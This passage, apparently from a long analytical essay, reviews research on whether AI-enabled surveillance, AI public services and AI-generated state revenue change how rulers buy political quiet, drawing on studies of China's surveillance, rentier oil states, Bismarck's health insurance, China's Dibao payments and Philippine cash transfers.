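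The evidence for the theory is fairly good but disputed. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with small winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, while those with large ones got better access to health care and electricity. Critics showed in 2008 that the theory's main statistical tests had not properly separated coalition size from democracy in general. In reply, Siverson, Smith and their co-authors accepted the criticism of the method but reported that new tests still supported the theory. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises the more basic objection that the idea of a selectorate may not mean much in autocracies without working rules for choosing a leader. Coalition size is also hard to measure under a dictator, because he may not know how many people's support he needs.

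### Finding the organisers

The ruler in the worked example pays everybody because he can't tell who would revolt. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, bases a theory of surveillance on this problem. People in dictatorships hide their opinions from the police. A few are radicals, who would organise a protest, and many more are moderates, who might join one. Jailing a radical costs less than buying him off, but the ruler has to find him first. Until then, the ruler provides pensions, clinics and other universal benefits, which win over enough moderates to keep the radicals from gathering a crowd. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu therefore expects better information to lead to more arrests and less welfare.

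A ruler with good information could also give benefits to selected people. Xu thinks this usually works badly, because the cost grows with every recipient and unequal handouts anger the neighbours. A radical can also take the money and still protest, and the ruler can stop paying once the danger has passed. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that are not rentier states, because governments short of money have more reason to seek a cheaper alternative to welfare.

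To test the theory, Xu used China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the central government largely paid for. County governments fund both police and welfare, so a county faces some of the same choices as a small state. The system's first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a known petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who stopped the petitioner from travelling.

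About 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, while some 280 had not. Xu applied difference-in-differences to county spending between 1994 and 2007. A second test used the street cameras that the authorities introduced in 660 pilot counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012, along with a database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017.

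| Outcome | Difference from counties without the system |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 11.6% higher; 3.6% in the estimate Xu treats as a lower bound |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Agricultural spending | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Education spending | No clear difference |
| Political prisoners (camera test) | 0.095 more per county per year; the average was 0.13 |
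| Hospital beds (camera test) | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain output (camera test) | 4.7% lower |

These are differences in growth. Welfare spending still rose in the counties with surveillance, but by less than elsewhere, so better information slowed the growth of benefits without making them unnecessary. The prisoner figure comes to roughly one extra arrest per county every ten years, which is large relative to the average. A single arrest may be enough to prevent a march if it removes the one person who would have organised it.

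Both groups of counties followed similar trends before the system arrived, but there is still reason for caution because the spending data cover only two years after the first phase. Xu also used awards for good work on the project to identify the 40 early prefectures, so their police may have been unusually ambitious. Grain output is an odd measure of whether a government is buying support. The camera test found no clear change in welfare centres or school enrolment.

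Golden Shield also differs from an AI service in that it was built to watch people and gave them no benefits. Xu uses this to argue that more efficient clinics can't explain the fall in welfare spending. We can therefore infer little from the findings about a system that both treats patients and collects information about them. Xu's argument against selective benefits may also be weaker for such a system, since software can assess and serve each extra person at very little cost.

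### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest (a typical-sized swing) increased purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

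It is hard to tell whether facial recognition reduces protests, because places that buy it after protests may well go on having more of them than quiet places that buy none. A simple comparison would therefore make the technology look useless. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using rain, thunder and wind, which affect whether a protest takes place on a given day but are outside police control. When the weather favoured unrest, unrest increased less in places with more police facial recognition than in places with less. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while the cameras alone had no effect.

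Although the weather was random, purchases of the technology were not, so places with more of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked one possible difference using contracts from outside the police, such as those of public hospitals and schools. These contracts had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that well-run or technically advanced local governments don't explain the result. This check doesn't test the effect of AI services, because those contracts were also with facial-recognition firms. The main estimate is only moderately precise, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

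Two further findings bear on how fast force becomes cheaper. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought surveillance technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of nearly half, and many of these were for commercial customers. Government spending on surveillance therefore helps pay for better surveillance, although an AI medical service could presumably improve its suppliers' products similarly.

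*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar result with a different method. It compares the locations of 136,330 protests in China with those of cameras that software detected in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras, but cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Being identified therefore seems to deter people much more than being seen. Cameras did reduce protests within about 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

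### Habit and error

Even effective surveillance may not work for long. In Xu's data, the number of political prisoners in counties with and without the new cameras had converged by 2017. Xu couldn't tell whether the police had run out of dissidents to arrest or people had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied ordinary obedience using two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. New surveillance made citizens markedly more compliant, but the effect faded as they got used to it and revised their view of the risks. Adding more surveillance did not restore the initial increase. Complying with everyday rules is very different from giving up on revolt, though, and facial recognition could keep helping the police find organisers after everybody else had stopped noticing it.

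Mistakes also limit AI surveillance. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the alerts, or investigate them and make thousands of new enemies. If they raise the threshold for an alert, they get fewer false alarms but miss more real threats.

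In the model, k is how much more a person expects to lose by revolting than by staying at home, so punishing innocent people reduces it. If rebels lose $100 but people who stay at home have a 30 per cent risk of losing $100, k is only $70. The ruler then has to pay $130 to keep people quiet instead of $100.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing can change this arithmetic. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, and a second check could clear many of them. They are more convincing when they say that people adapt and that local officials manipulate the data. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Abuses like this taught people that a green code depended on politics as well as health. Anger at the whole system of controls helped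 cause the protests of November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

Those protests spread through several cities without needing many organisers, because millions of people shared the same grievance. Arresting individuals is a poor response to that kind of movement. Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but they did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. The government survived by shooting people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that more than thirty thousand may have died. Better technology may reduce the need for violence on ordinary days, but a ruler may still be willing to use it in a crisis.

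### When benefits are worth buying

The order in which AI services and surveillance arrive may matter as much as their final cost. In the earlier example, where quiet costs $1 billion, suppose that surveillance good enough to halve p costs $300 million a year. The ruler saves $700 million by buying it. If AI services have already cut the cost of quiet to $100 million, the same surveillance would cost him $200 million more than it saved. Similarly, a ruler who already has effective surveillance gains little extra quiet by building an AI health service.

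Surveillance has a head start in China, where police were buying facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s. No government has yet shown anything like a 90 per cent fall in the cost of public services, and DoctorSV still relies on thousands of doctors. Nor has anyone shown that surveillance halves the chance of a successful revolt. Beraja and colleagues found a reduction of a quarter for weather-driven unrest. Even if p fell by as much, which is a generous assumption, the ruler in the example would still have to spend $500 million on benefits.

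Rulers with AI are most likely to choose benefits where discontent is broad and has no obvious leaders to arrest, where they need millions of votes, or where they need healthy, skilled workers whose taxes fund the government. A ruler who doubts that surveillance will keep working may also provide cheap services as insurance, because restoring benefits during a crisis would look weak and come too late to earn much trust.

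Benefits become unnecessary when p falls below k/R, which is 10 per cent in the example. This is most likely where opposition depends on a few people the police can identify and the ruler does not need everyone else's work and votes. Piven and Cloward's placid poor would then get nothing unless the ruler chose to provide it. He might still fund clinics out of pride or decency, but citizens could not make him continue.

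In the model, services and surveillance are separate purchases, but an AI service may provide both. The records that make an app like DoctorSV useful to patients also give its operator a lot of information about them. A ruler who would not pay for either the service or the surveillance alone might pay for the two together. Xu's finding that better information reduces welfare could then fail to hold, because the ruler keeps getting information only if people keep using the service.

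## What happens when the state no longer lives on its citizens' work

Most governments live on taxes, so they lose money when their citizens are ill, badly educated or on strike. An oil state's government can live on revenue from wells that need only a small workforce. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and several writers on AI expect automation to put ordinary governments in a similar position. The comparison doesn't show how those governments would treat their citizens, because some oil rulers have spent lavishly on their people and others have left them in misery.

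### How oil money changes a government

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, applying it to states that receive large payments from foreigners. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, narrowed the definition to states where money from abroad dominates the economy, only a few people are involved in producing it, and the government is the main recipient. A country that depends on tourism doesn't qualify, because much of its population works to serve the tourists. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, 2 or 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil wealth, which supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue.

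Oil money could protect a ruler in three ways.

The government can tax people less, and people who pay little tax may ask for less say in government. Beblawi wrote that citizens who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". The idea comes from the history of England and France, where kings who needed money had to bargain with the people who had it. The political scientist John Waterbury objected that it didn't fit the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

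The government can also spend more. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, bought land from leading families at prices well above its market value. Gulf governments later provided free or very cheap schools and clinics, and a government job for most citizens who wanted one. Beblawi remarks that these employees usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. A merchant who depends on government contracts is unlikely to fund an opposition party.

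Finally, oil revenue pays for repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

Beblawi insisted that a rentier state's income come from abroad, because a government living on domestic rents still needs a productive economy at home, and therefore productive people. If AI did most of the work, a government could tax profits earned entirely within its borders and still need few of its citizens.

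Using AI to deliver services doesn't by itself make a government less dependent on its taxpayers. El Salvador pays for much of DoctorSV with development-bank loans, which the government will have to repay out of its ordinary revenue. If anything, the app makes the government more dependent on taxpayers. To become a rentier state, a country would also have to earn its income from AI.

### Comfort without influence, or neglect

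Two works from 2025 apply the theory to AI and reach different conclusions about how people would live.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served people tolerably well because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and police, and officials who apply the law. AI could take over all three roles. In the paper's milder scenario, crime falls, minor corruption declines and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A government could then cut back civil liberties with less risk to itself.

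Giving people money doesn't restore the leverage they had as taxpayers, and may weaken their position further. Suppose an accountant loses her job to software and receives $2,000 a month from a tax on AI companies. She now depends on payments from a government that no longer needs her taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost theirs over the state.

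In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect most people to get much less. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that builds a school gets its money back when the pupils grow up and pay taxes. If AI does all the work, those pupils will never earn a taxable wage, so the school is purely an expense. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always prefer a human teacher, but think this won't help if nobody has a reason to pay for the school. They add that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind states that didn't.

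Carvalho (2025) similarly argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites would have reason to undo public education and no reason to support a basic income. But he presents this as an unlikely catastrophe worth preparing for, while Drago and Laine regard neglect as the default.

The disagreement matters for any attempt to buy quiet with services. In Kulveit and colleagues' mild scenario, an AI doctor treats everyone, and people stay quiet partly because they are comfortable and partly because protest no longer works. (In their harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy.) If Drago and Laine are right, most people never get that care, and a ruler who wants quiet has to rely on force or despair. Public budgets should eventually show which is happening. As wages became a smaller source of revenue, spending on schools and health would fall if the state were neglecting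 people, whereas it could keep rising if people were comfortable but powerless.

Some oil states have used their revenue to improve their citizens' lives, while others have left most people poor. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children died young in 1971, but only 9 did by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 per thousand to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

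Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers prefer to keep oil money for themselves and share it when they fear revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in Dhofar province. Their explanation fits the previous section's model of bargaining under threat and suggests that the source of a government's income does not by itself make it generous or neglectful.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt will protect people in the future. They argue that a ruler who gave in could later return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. The danger of a reversal is real, since a ruler has the least reason to keep promises once the threat has passed. The claim about surveillance and drones is a forecast that the history of oil can't confirm. In China, facial recognition has reduced unrest but has not come close to ending it.

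### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first careful statistical test of the theory beyond the Middle East. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy. He tested whether countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later than their income, religion, region and earlier score would predict.

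Ross estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. A new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many people and bring governments little revenue, had no such effect.

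Ross also found some support for each of the three mechanisms, though each explained little. When he controlled for how much governments relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent, so low taxation may explain about a sixth of it. Government spending accounted for 7 per cent and military spending for 6 per cent, but the evidence on military spending was weak. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, as people who objected to a tax rise did so quickly.

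A serious weakness of this design is that Saudi Arabia may be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil, and control variables are unlikely to capture them all. A stricter method, called fixed effects, compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent features such as geography. Ross also tried this method and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

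Haber and Menaldo (2011) built their challenge on this point in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. Using data going back to 1800 and focusing on changes within countries, they found no evidence that oil or minerals hold back democracy. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined individually, 19 became more democratic as resource income rose, eight became less democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

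Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies owned most of the developing world's oil industry and kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974, so a theory about governments that live on oil money could hardly apply before they received most of it.

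| Annual chance of becoming a democracy | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with less than $100 of oil income per person | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Countries with more than $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Countries with more than $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Over twenty years at the later rates, a country with little or no oil has about an even chance of becoming a democracy, while a major producer has about one chance in seven. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, which is why Haber and Menaldo found no oil curse when they looked at those states on their own, but the rest of the world democratized much faster.

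The gap after 1980 also appears when Andersen and Ross use fixed effects, so their reply is convincing for recent decades. But they say they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change, because they lack good data on when each government took control. The size of the effect also depends on the year they choose as the turning point. A typical rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if they choose 1980, and by almost five if they choose 1984.

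Latin America is an exception. The article *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning argues that rich families fear democracy less when the government can pay for schools and pensions from oil revenue instead of their wealth. AI income might reassure rich families in the same way, but probably not if they own the AI companies.

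### What taxes do to the people who pay them

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of paying tax from everything else that goes with oil. Two experiments tested it directly.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java. She randomly varied whether people thought of the district's budget as coming from their own taxes or from a windfall. Those who had taxes in mind were more willing to monitor the government and to take political action against the incumbent. This is good evidence about people's reactions, but a brief campaign is very different from years of paying tax or living on oil money.

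Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied tax collection in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Weigel randomly chose some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, and the provincial government sent property-tax collectors door to door there. Most residents had never received a demand for a formal tax. The share who paid rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points (31 per cent) more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or hand in an evaluation of its work. They were not just being polite, since taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

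Nearly nine in ten people in the taxed neighbourhoods didn't pay, yet participation there rose by almost a third. Being asked to pay may therefore matter as much as paying. A tax collector's visit shows people that the government exists, has a budget and could be expected to mend the road.

Neither experiment shows that people will stop taking part in politics once AI companies pay the taxes. Both tested what happens when taxation becomes more visible, whereas automation would relieve people of income tax after generations of voting, joining unions and reading newspapers, and those habits might last for decades. Unless the government abolished sales taxes, people without jobs would also keep paying them. And going to a public meeting is much less risky than protesting against a government that might arrest you.

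### The Gulf monarchies in 2011

The Arab uprisings of 2011 tested the other half of the theory, that oil money can buy political quiet. Kuwait announced in January that it would give every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and free basic food for more than a year. In February and March, Saudi Arabia promised packages worth roughly $130 billion. These funded both benefits, including half a million homes and higher public pay, and repression, including 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

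Saudi Arabia had only limited protests, mostly in its Eastern Province, but the money may not have been the reason. The government also banned demonstrations and filled the streets with police on the day activists had chosen for a mass protest. Many Saudis probably also feared the chaos they were watching on television.

King Hamad of Bahrain granted each family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, on 11 February 2011. Mass protests began three days later. Within two weeks more than 100,000 people were marching, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. In March, the richer Gulf monarchies promised Bahrain $10 billion in aid over ten years. Soon afterwards, troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the UAE entered Bahrain, and the government cleared the protesters' camp by force.

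Bahrain's king had far less to give away than his neighbours because the country had little oil per person. Bahrain still relied heavily on oil, as a typical rentier state does. It came third in Ross's ranking of countries by their reliance on fuel exports in 1995, well above Saudi Arabia.

More money might not have worked either. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia Muslims, while the royal family is Sunni and largely keeps Shia citizens out of the army and police. The protesters wanted an elected government and an end to discrimination. A cash grant offered them neither, and because it came three days before an announced protest, it made the government look afraid.

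An AI service would run into the same difficulty. It could shorten the wait for a doctor, which helps if people are angry about waiting. But even excellent care wouldn't resolve the grievance of a Shia graduate who can't join the police because of his religion. He might also wonder what the government planned to do with his medical records.

### Who would collect the money from AI

The history of oil before the 1970s suggests that the size of AI profits matters less than who receives them. Companies, mostly in the United States and China, now own the leading AI models and the data centres that run them. Most other governments import AI, which puts them in the position of a country that buys oil or, at best, one that pumps it for a foreign company in return for a modest royalty.

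Automation could therefore leave governments poorer before it makes any of them rich. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent in the United Kingdom. If half of employment income disappeared and nothing replaced the lost taxes, the US government would lose about a third of its revenue just as millions more people needed support. An oil boom, by contrast, raises government revenue and usually leaves existing jobs in place.

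Governments could tax profits and investments more heavily, but companies and investors can move their money abroad. Dorrell describes a study in which International Monetary Fund researchers examined a 15 per cent tax on capital income in the United Kingdom. The tax reduced inequality, but households' total income fell by more than twice what the tax raised. The trade-off would improve if AI made the economy grow very fast, or if many countries agreed on a common tax.

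A government short of cash might find AI services especially attractive. It couldn't afford to pay every unemployed worker a decent income, but it could give all of them a free AI tutor, lawyer and doctor for much less. People couldn't use these services to pay the rent, however. Such a government would be buying quiet because it was poor, which is nearly the reverse of the Gulf case.

Countries that host the leading AI companies could end up closer to the oil states. If such a country taxed these companies heavily or took them over, it would receive money from customers around the world while employing few people to earn it. It would then meet every part of Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. The obvious remedy for inequality is for the government to collect AI profits and share them out, but this would create the rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, unless citizens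 owned part of the AI companies.

### Norway, votes and abundance

Norway is the standard counterexample to this argument. It gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, yet it is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press long before it found oil, and that few countries share that history.

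Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. This concedes more than they seem to intend, because the countries most likely to earn a fortune from AI include several old democracies. Andersen and Ross likewise note that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. If AI income works like oil income, it should worry citizens of dictatorships much more than citizens of established democracies such as Norway.

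Yet the theory is about a government that needs almost none of its citizens' work, and nobody has seen a democracy like that, including Norway. Most Norwegian adults work, and most government revenue comes from sources other than oil. The country still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, who could bring it to a halt if they stopped working.

Votes might still protect people when the state no longer depends on their work. Pensioners no longer work and often pay little income tax, but politicians in rich democracies are afraid of cutting their pensions. A retired cleaner's vote counts as much as a working surgeon's. To take that power away, a government would have to cancel elections, rig them or ignore the results, and it would need judges, election officials and police to go along with it. A democracy could automate most of its economy and still keep humans in those jobs.

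Kulveit and colleagues tentatively suggest that a government that depends on a few AI companies for its revenue will listen to them closely. Voters may have to choose between parties that all take the same advice from the same AI systems. This could happen without anyone rigging an election, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary lobbying, which democracies have survived so far.

Another objection is that AI could make generosity so cheap that rulers wouldn't need a reason for it. Suppose health and education cost 20 per cent of national income today. If AI cut their cost by 90 per cent and made the economy ten times larger, the same services would cost 0.2 per cent. Even a fairly selfish ruler might pay that to be popular, or to avoid watching people suffer.

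Drago and Laine respond that greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. Equatorial Guinea is stronger evidence for their view. Its government had as much resource income per person as Oman's, and vaccines and clean water are among the cheapest ways to save a child's life, yet children kept dying. Low cost makes it easier for rulers to be kind if they are already inclined to be, or if they face voters or rebels.

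Abundance would still make generous rule more likely, because rulers differ in character and more of them will be generous when it costs them almost nothing. Their subjects might live very well, but they would have no way to make a less generous successor keep providing for them.

### How far the shift has gone

Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of the US economy stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. A narrower measure, counting only employees' pay and benefits, is about half of all income earned in the country. It peaked around 1970 and has declined since.

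The 60 per cent figure is higher because it also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for their work. AI did not start the decline in employees' share. Economists were already arguing about the labour share before chatbots existed, and attributed its fall to weaker unions, foreign competition and the growth of very large companies.

The share of government revenue that comes from workers helps indicate whether a state still needs them. Drago and Laine propose watching for the moment when rich countries' budgets begin to resemble those of oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while oil supplied about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The US government is still far from being able to live on taxes from machines. Dorrell quotes an estimate by Acemoglu that taxes add around 25 per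 cent to the cost of employing someone in the United States, but only 5 per cent to the cost of software and equipment. This gives American employers a reason to automate jobs whose wages their government still depends on.

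## Whether benefits reduce protest and rebellion

A ruler with the money and motive to provide benefits may still not gain political quiet. Researchers have tested the effects of insurance, cash, pensions, guaranteed jobs and television, though not yet of AI services, and their results conflict. Cash payments reduced violence in the Philippines for a while, but Germany's health insurance, perhaps the most famous attempt to buy off an opposition movement, increased that movement's vote.

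### Bismarck and the socialists

Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor until 1890, tried to suppress the socialists before he offered workers benefits. In 1878, after two attempts to kill the emperor, his government outlawed most activities of the socialist party. Within a year it had banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications, but socialists could still run for parliament as individuals. A law of 1883 then gave industrial workers medical care and up to 13 weeks of sick pay of at least half the local wage. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers the rest. Bismarck wanted his social policy to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed".

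Bismarck's health insurance law increased the socialist vote rather than reducing it, Kersting found in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (2025). About 35 per cent of Prussia's blue-collar workers already had health insurance through a firm, a craft or a miners' guild, so the law changed little for them. Kersting used difference-in-differences to compare constituencies where the law newly covered many workers with those where it newly covered few, using data from 229 constituencies and seven elections between 1874 and 1890. Kersting also controlled for how many blue-collar workers lived in each constituency, because they were the socialists' main voters.

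Newly insured workers made up about 5 per cent of the population on average. Where their share was 2.15 points higher (one standard deviation), the socialists gained an extra 1.6 percentage points of the vote between 1881 and 1884. This is a large effect, since the socialists' average gain was about two points. The parties that supported Bismarck seem to have lost votes in the same places, though that estimate is less certain. In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party, which helped to end Bismarck's career.

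The insurance scheme began only after the 1884 election, so voters in that election were reacting to the law and not to any treatment they had received. Kersting's explanation is that workers believed the socialists had won the law for them. Bismarck told parliament that even his modest reforms would not exist if social democracy did not frighten people, and the socialists quoted him in their campaigns.

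The insurance was meant to tie workers to the state, but it also gave the opposition party useful organisations to run. The law let workers join mutual funds instead of the other local schemes, and the party held more than 1,000 events to recruit members. In 1885 about 800,000 workers joined, nearly a fifth of everyone insured, even though employers paid nothing towards these funds.

Bismarck still benefited, because the socialist party became less revolutionary. Its members of parliament began to bargain over legislation, and its radicals don't seem to have attracted the new voters, since the socialists' gains from the insurance were not largest where people subscribed to the radicals' illegal newspaper. Some historians therefore consider the reform a success that reconciled workers to the German state. A ruler who fears a revolution might accept a more moderate opposition that wins more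 votes, but a ruler who fears losing an election would not.

Kersting's method can't show how the law affected the socialist vote overall, because it detects only differences between constituencies. If the law also turned some voters against the socialists everywhere, the results would not include that loss. The study also measures votes rather than strikes or riots. Still, its results give little support to the idea that benefits and force reinforce each other. The socialists did no worse in constituencies where the government had banned one of their organisations, and the insurance may have helped them slightly more there.

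### China's payments to possible troublemakers

Bismarck's insurance covered a whole class of workers by law, whereas officials have far more choice over who receives China's Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, known as Dibao. Dibao pays cash to households below a local poverty line, but only 20 to 30 per cent of entitled households received it, according to a 2012 study cited by Leng in *How China's 'dibao' social safety net is being used to silence dissent*.

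In *Buying Inertia*, Pan (2015) argues that officials use some of this discretion to help people who might cause trouble. They may tell a poor street vendor to ask her relatives for money, but help an equally poor man with his benefits paperwork because he is thinking of petitioning the government. The rules are complicated enough for both decisions to look correct.

Officials first have to find out who might cause trouble. Many Chinese neighbourhoods have block captains, mostly retired or laid-off women who watch their neighbours, but in some places few residents know them. Pan used former prisoners as a rough proxy for possible troublemakers, because China also imprisons people for protesting. She estimated that 43 per cent of neighbourhoods with well-known block captains had former prisoners on Dibao, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

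This kind of targeting annoys the neighbours. Pan surveyed administrators in 97 neighbourhoods in four cities about their main difficulties with Dibao. Where former prisoners received it, there was a 55 per cent chance that administrators mentioned residents' complaints, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. Payments to disabled people made no such difference. Only 12 neighbourhoods had former prisoners on Dibao, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 64 percentage points. Most of the complaints went no further than the neighbourhood office, and Pan saw no difference in actual protest.

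Paying people who have already protested can lead to more protest. Pan recounts how a group of veterans in Jiangxi province petitioned together in 2006 and each got 100 yuan a month. They petitioned again the next year, and the county doubled the payment and promised to raise it by 15 per cent every year. In 2010 thousands of veterans gathered in the provincial capital to sing revolutionary songs and ask for benefits. A villager who had worked for the government for six months in the 1960s saw what a neighbour had received and decided to petition too.

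For her book *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), Pan used software to find real-world protests in social media posts. The chapter *Triggering Backlash* reports that cities that gave more Dibao to targeted groups had more protests about welfare, and their residents trusted the government less. According to another chapter, *Repressing with Social Assistance*, the aid may not make recipients less contentious on average, but it did deter specific activities by those whom officials watched closely. Dibao gives officials a reason to keep visiting recipients, who come to depend on those officials. The visits may therefore do more than the money to keep people quiet.

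### Unrest also brings relief

The Jiangxi veterans had drawn a reasonable conclusion, because Chinese officials do respond to threats. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (not the Xu who wrote the surveillance study) tested this by sending online requests to 2,103 county governments. About a third of the counties answered an ordinary request. As Wu explains in a replication of the study, counties were considerably more responsive when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. Writers who said they were loyal members of the Communist Party got no clear advantage.

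American states behaved similarly during the black uprisings of the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Political Response to Black Insurgency*, Fording (2001) compared political violence with the share of people receiving family welfare payments and the share in prison. He tested whether governments were responding to a group's demands, as they would to any other lobby, or trying to restore order. The results mostly supported the second explanation. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) also argue that European elites offered social policies after the Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 when they believed that workers might really revolt.

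These studies support half of Piven and Cloward's thesis, that disorder wins relief, but they also show why the other half, that relief restores order, is so hard to test. Suppose a government sends extra money to ten restless cities and none to ten calm ones. Protests in the restless cities fall from 50 a year to 30, while the calm cities have 10 throughout. The money may have worked well, but comparing the two groups afterwards would show three times as many protests in the cities that got it. Pan's comparison of cities could have this problem if officials targeted more Dibao at places where people were already angry.

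The bias can also make benefits look more effective than they are. Knutsen and Rasmussen's *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2017) covers 140 countries, with data going back to the 1880s. Autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, but their schemes covered fewer people. Autocracies with pensions were also less likely to break down. But a dictator who feels secure may be more willing to set up a scheme that pays out in thirty years. If so, stability would explain the pensions.

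If the effect is real, it probably comes mostly from keeping key supporters loyal, not from calming crowds. Knutsen and Rasmussen argue that autocrats give pensions to the groups they most need. A 45-year-old army officer who expects a pension at 60 has a personal reason to keep the regime in power until then and for decades after. A pension also addresses the commitment problem described earlier, since a legal entitlement is harder to take back than a one-off gift.

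### Cash, jobs and armed rebellion

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when governments send money to restless places. In 2009 the Philippines began paying cash to poor families in 65 villages, chosen at random from 130, while the other 65 waited until 2011. Families that sent their children to school and had them vaccinated received about $200 to $370 a year, at most 23 per cent of the poverty line.

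Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, examined the army's records of violent incidents in these villages, most of them involving communist rebels. In 2009 the number of incidents dropped sharply in the villages with payments while it kept rising in the others. The army also judged that rebels had less influence where families got the money. The violence does not seem to have shifted to nearby villages, which also had slightly fewer incidents.

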